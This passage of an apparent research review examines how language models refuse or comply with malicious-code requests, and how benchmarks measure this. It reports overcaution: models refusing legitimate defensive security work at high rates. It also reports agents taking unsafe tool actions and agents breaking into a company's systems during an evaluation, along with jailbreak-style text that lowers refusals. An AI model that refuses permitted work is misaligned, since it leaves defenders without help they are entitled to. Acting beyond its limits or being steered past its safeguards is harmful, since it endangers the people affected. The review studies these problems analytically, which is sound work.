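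The mechanisms can't be completely separate, because Tian and colleagues found that a model that lost its refusals on general topics also lost them on malicious code. One explanation that fits both findings is that conversation and code share a refusal mechanism, which competes with the tendency to start writing a program. Suppose the scores of refusal words exceed those of all other openings by 2, so that the odds of a refusal are e² to 1, a probability of 88%. If training on code raises the other openings by 3, the odds fall to e⁻¹ to 1, a probability of 27%, even though the model detects the harm just as clearly. No one has shown that this happens in coding models, but *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes something comparable in a multilingual model, which detected harm in much the same way across languages but refused more often in some than in others.

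Agents raise a related problem because they can call tools as well as write text. Gupta and colleagues gave five models matching requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe action when tools were available. The model with the 10% rate seldom used tools, but every tool call it made on a harmful request was unsafe. The wording of the two sets of requests also differed slightly, because the requests with tools named the tools.

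In four of the five models, the signal along the refusal direction was weaker when tools were available, and in all five a weaker signal predicted unsafe actions. Restoring the signal prevented only some of these actions, mostly by stopping the model from using a tool rather than by making it act more safely, so the refusal direction explains part of the difference. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that models with tools still had considerable information about harmfulness but applied a different threshold for refusing. Much of the change appeared as soon as a tool was available, before anyone told the model to use it.

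## What refusal rates on malicious-code requests show about understanding

A model's decision to refuse a harmful request can depend on whether it has tools and whether the answer would be prose or code. A refusal rate, the share of requests in a set that a model declines, therefore depends heavily on which requests the set contains. Researchers usually quote it as a measure of safety. People may also read it as a measure of harm recognition, on the assumption that a model that recognised harm would refuse more often.

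### Thirteen sets of requests

The May 2026 review *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* compares 13 public sets of malicious-code requests from 2023 to 2025. The smallest has 100 requests, of which about ten concern malware or hacking, and the largest has 12,662. Researchers wrote some sets by hand, built another mainly from malicious programs on GitHub, and used language models to generate the largest.

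The sets also differ in how they present the task: most describe a program in words, while others supply part of a program, spread a request over several messages, or give the task to an agent. One set, Scam2Prompt, contains 1,559 innocent requests that a developer might make, and tests whether the resulting code includes the address of a scam website. Depending on the model, 12.7% to 43.8% of the answers did, though the researchers had picked requests that earlier models failed. Refusing would be wrong here, because the user has asked for nothing harmful. The failure is more like JADEPUFFER's borrowed payment address than like a decision to help a criminal.

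Someone also has to decide which answers count as refusals. None of the 13 sets reports how well independent raters agreed about this. One team used scripts that checked what the code did on an isolated machine, and others relied on a language model as judge. Even a fairly good judge can distort a low rate. Suppose a model really refuses 5% of requests and the judge mislabels 10% of answers in each direction. The measured rate would be

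0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14

which is nearly three times the true one.

The requests also need labels. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier test sets for marking requests safe or unsafe without stating any criteria, as if the answer were obvious. Only one of the 13 sets in its review explains why each request is harmful. The right label for a request to encrypt a folder depends on whose folder it is, which the request may not mention.

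The review does not average the refusal rates, because a model that refuses 80% of the requests in each of two sets may be doing something different in each.

### One benchmark taken apart

*RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models, including ChatGPT-4, on 473 requests for malicious code. The models are long out of date, but later researchers have reused the requests, so how the set works still matters.

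| Request | Number | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| In words, with openly malicious terms | 80 | 60.80 |
| In words, without such terms | 102 | 28.43 |
| In words, with added text meant to defeat safeguards | 100 | 36.18 |
| Complete a malicious program | 100 | 15.36 |
| Translate a malicious program into another language | 91 | 7.29 |

The models refused 40.36% of the requests made in words and 11.52% of those that supplied code. The overall refusal rate was 28.71%, but this depends on the mix of requests, which was 282 in words and 191 with code. If those counts were swapped, the same two rates would give an overall rate of 23.17%.

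Chen and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that replacing malicious terms with a description makes models less likely to refuse. This is plausible, but the rows don't establish it. The researchers collected 182 descriptions of malicious programs and sorted them by whether they contained such a term, so the two groups describe different programs, which may account for some of the difference in refusal rates.

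The labels are fairly reliable for refusals. ChatGPT-4 labelled all 5,203 answers, which the review's tables don't mention, and Chen and colleagues checked 269 of the labels by hand. In that sample, ChatGPT-4 found all 60 refusals but wrongly counted five other answers as refusals. It did much worse on unclear answers, such as fragments of code that made no sense, and marked 27 of 38 as compliance. Nobody ran the code, so an answer could count as compliance even if its code didn't work.

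### Why supplying code might lower the rate

All 11 models refused less often when the request contained code. ChatGPT-4's rate fell from 53.90% to 8.90%.

Perhaps the models understood the code less well than a description of it. Chen and colleagues suggest that code is more abstract, and that working out what it does leaves them less attention for safety. The models also refused more often when the malicious code was in Python (15.82%) than in Go (4.33%), and the researchers suggest that models understand Python better because they have seen more of it. If so, the lower refusal rates would reflect a failure to recognize the program's function or purpose. But the Python and Go samples were different programs, and the Python ones may have been more obviously malicious.

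Another explanation for the low refusal rate is a gap in refusal training. Chen and colleagues point out that the usual datasets for teaching models human preferences contain almost no malicious code. Because models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, a model trained on these datasets might represent a program as harmful without having learned to refuse. In that case, the low rate would not show whether the model understands the code.

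The type of task may also affect how often models refuse. A model can translate a program line by line if it knows what each line does when it runs, without working out what the program is for. Completing a program requires more understanding of the whole, and the models refused to do it about twice as often. But the missing part averaged only 3.8 lines, and filling it in counted as compliance even if the new lines were harmless by themselves.

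Chen and colleagues also blame the length of the input, but their evidence for this is weak. They report figures for six ranges of length, which add up to 100% for each task, so they seem to be shares of all the refusals rather than refusal rates. For completion requests, the figures fall from 65.68% to zero as the requests get longer. But if most of the requests were short, most of the refusals would come from short requests even if length made no difference.

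Asking each model, in a fresh conversation, what the supplied program is for could separate these explanations, but Chen and colleagues did not do this. A model that identified the program as ransomware but had still translated it would have understood enough to refuse. Most of the newer models that Ryan and colleagues tested caught most malicious packages when asked to look for them, so for such models poor comprehension is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

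### Programs and explanations

Many test sets mix requests for malware with requests for knowledge about harmful techniques. In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, Young and Moody (2026), who also wrote the review, tried to separate the two. They gathered 17,175 requests from four existing sets and filtered them down to 3,133. Five language models from different companies then labelled each request as asking for either a working program or information in words, and the researchers used the majority label. After a final check of length and quality, 1,554 requests for malicious programs and 388 for information remained.

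The judges mostly agreed. Young and Moody measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is how often two judges gave a request the same label, and Pₑ is how often they would do so by chance. For the requests on which all five judges gave a usable answer, κ was 0.876. If the two labels were about equally common, Pₑ would be about 0.5, and pairs of judges would have agreed about 94% of the time. For the RMCBench requests, κ was −0.001 even though the judges nearly always agreed, because practically every label was the same and Pₑ was therefore close to 1.

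Because no people labelled the requests, the models' agreement doesn't establish that they drew the distinction correctly. This is a minor concern for a question as simple as whether someone wants a program. Human raters are also imperfect. In a study of conversational safety that Young and Moody cite, GPT-4's ratings correlated with the reference labels at 0.59, and the median human rater's at 0.51.

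Young and Moody's choice of the 388 information requests is a bigger problem. All of them come from a general set of harmful requests that also covers fraud, weapons and disinformation, and the examples given to the judges include planning a terrorist attack and insider trading. If a model refuses these more often than requests for malware, the reason may be their subject rather than the kind of answer they ask for. Young and Moody use the same 388 requests in their unpublished benchmark, so this could explain some of the gap they report between how often coding models refuse to explain and how often they refuse to write programs. A fairer comparison would use the 129 program requests from the same general set. An even better one would ask for both a program and an explanation of the same piece of malware.

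Separating requests to write malware from requests to explain it is still worthwhile. In an invented example, Model A refuses to write malware but explains how it works, and Model B writes malware but refuses to explain it.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses requests for programs | 90% | 10% |
| Refuses requests for explanations | 10% | 90% |
| Overall rate, 50 programs and 50 explanations | 50% | 50% |
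| Overall rate, 80 programs and 20 explanations | 74% | 26% |

On an evenly mixed set, the models have the same refusal rate, although a criminal who wanted working ransomware would get it from B and rarely from A. On the other set, A refuses almost three times as often as B. Neither result establishes whether A recognises the harm in a program or has only learned to decline requests that begin with "write".

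### What a refusal or an answer can establish

A model may refuse a request because of its wording, so a high refusal rate on harmful requests means little without the rate on harmless ones. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that two rival explanations of Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour predicted a 99% refusal rate on harmful requests equally well, and could be told apart only by how the model treated harmless requests. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and 95% of harmless ones barely distinguishes between the two.

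Answering doesn't show that a model missed the harm either, since it may have assumed the user had permission. *PentestEval* (2025) tested models on penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's consent. In 648 runs that required writing or revising an exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), the models refused only six times. They may have accepted the tasks as legitimate testing, or never considered whether they were. The researchers reran the refused tasks and left the refusals out of the scores, which is reasonable in a test of skill, but they did not investigate the reasons for the refusals.

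Security work supplies many harmless requests in alarming words, because defenders have to talk about attacks.

### Defenders whom models refuse

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses because it mistakes them for harmful ones. Bhatt and colleagues tested models on borderline requests, which concern security and may look malicious but aren't. Most of the models refused fewer than 15% of these requests, but CodeLlama-70B refused 70%. The paper concluded that many models could help with most borderline requests and still refuse most harmful ones.

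*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed how three models from 2024 responded to 2,390 real, legitimate requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, counting vague or evasive answers as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests about making a system harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about reading logs.

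Language models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but they sorted real requests by keyword instead of rewording each one. The students who wrote "payload" may therefore also have been asking about more sensitive tasks.

The listed words also explain fewer of the refusals than the headline suggests. The published rates imply that only about 5% of requests, roughly 120, contained a listed word, and that these account for around 37 of the 291 refusals. The other 250 or so refused requests contained none. Similarly, a classifier that knew only whether a request contained alarming words or a claim of permission barely predicted refusals (AUROC 0.572), while one that used a numerical summary of the request's whole meaning did much better (0.827).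 The models seem to have been reacting to how closely a request was related to attacks, which is less crude than matching keywords but isn't the same as working out who would be harmed.

Models refused requests more often when students said they were on the defending team or had permission, 21.8% of the time compared with 11.6%. When such a statement appeared with an alarming word, the rate was 50%, though by the same arithmetic this is half of only about ten requests. When Campbell and colleagues removed the statements and retried the same tasks, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is closer to a proper test, because the task stays the same while the stated consent changes. But they describe rewording the refused requests. If they retried only those, the rate could not have risen, and some of the fall may be ordinary variation between attempts.

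Campbell and colleagues see the effect as a failure to reason about authorization. They also raise a more charitable reading. Anyone can claim to have permission, and attackers have a reason to. If attackers make the claim more often than defenders do, a sensible reader who can't check it should become more suspicious. A model that does this could understand the situation better than one that accepts every claim, or it could have learned that such claims tend to come before refusals in its training data, and the refusal rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

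Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, studied more recent models with 430 tasks based on software with a known security flaw. In each task, the model first has to explain the flaw, then write a minimal demonstration that triggers it, and finally write a working exploit. Explanations count as safe and exploits as risky. For the demonstrations, three security experts judged how much work would remain to turn a correct answer into an attack, on a scale from one to four. Demonstrations at the top two levels count as risky.

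Five of the seven proprietary models refused every risky request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones, which is a serious problem for defenders. They still refused risky requests 38 to 72 percentage points more often than safe ones, so they weren't refusing indiscriminately. The three open models rarely refused anything, and succeeded on 59% to 64% of the risky tasks that Saebo and colleagues could check automatically.

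The demonstrations are the most useful part for judging understanding. Their instructions are much the same at every level of risk, but the flaw changes, so a model has to work out what its answer would let someone do. The other two proprietary models, which answered some of the risky requests, were poor at telling low-risk demonstrations from high-risk ones. Alarming instructions don't easily explain that result, and it suggests that these models weren't judging consequences well.

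The judgement is difficult for people too. Pairs of experts gave the same score only 52.5% of the time, and about one pair in six disagreed about whether a demonstration was safe or risky. Still, the scale seems to track something real, because when Saebo and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a demonstration from the top level, it produced working exploits for 26 of 27 tasks, up from 15 without one.

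Unnecessary refusals have already affected a real emergency. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Saebo and colleagues report that leading models refused to help with critical defensive work, and that Hugging Face switched to open models it could run itself.

### How developers handle dual-use code

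An ordinary refusal depends on judging a user's purpose from the request. OpenAI's safe-completion training, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, puts more weight on whether the answer is safe, and rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within that limit. Someone who asks about a piece of ransomware might be told why it needs two keys but not be given a working program.

This approach assumes that a model often can't determine the purpose of a request, and that the content of an answer is a better guide to the danger. The experts' scale in *CyberDualEval* similarly measures what an answer would contribute to an attack, whoever asks. The approach works well when a less detailed answer would satisfy an honest user, but less well for a file-encryption routine, because backup tools and ransomware need the same code and a partial answer is no use to either. The model then has to either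 guess the purpose or provide the code to anyone who asks, in which case some of this otherwise harmless code will end up in ransomware.

Under verified-access schemes, the company judges a user's purpose instead of leaving that to the model. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme lets people who do security work verify who they are and get help that the company restricts for others. Anthropic went further and limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, to a research preview. Such schemes assume that someone's identity and job are good evidence of what they will do with the code, and that nobody else is using their account. The company checks users' claims to have permission, which answers the objection that anyone can make such a claim. These schemes also make refusal rates harder to interpret. If a model helps a verified user more often, the company may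 have relaxed its safeguards for that account, and the model may understand no more about the user's purpose.

Developers use system cards, the documents they publish with new models, to report how the models respond to malicious coding requests. Anthropic's cards have reported the refusal rate on malicious requests alongside the success rate on harmless and dual-use ones. Reporting both prevents a model that refuses everything from looking good. But the testers decide in advance which requests are malicious, so the scores assume that each request contains enough information to determine its purpose. A model could do well on both measures by learning which phrasings testers regard as malicious.

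Verified access could make it easier to test whether a model recognizes harm, because testers could vary only the owner's consent. They could send the same request for encryption code twice, with the system confirming in only one case that the user owns the machine. If the model helped only the confirmed owner, testers would still have to check that it was responding to what ownership means for the person whose files are at stake, not just to the presence of a confirmation. For example, they could have the system confirm that the user owns a different machine.
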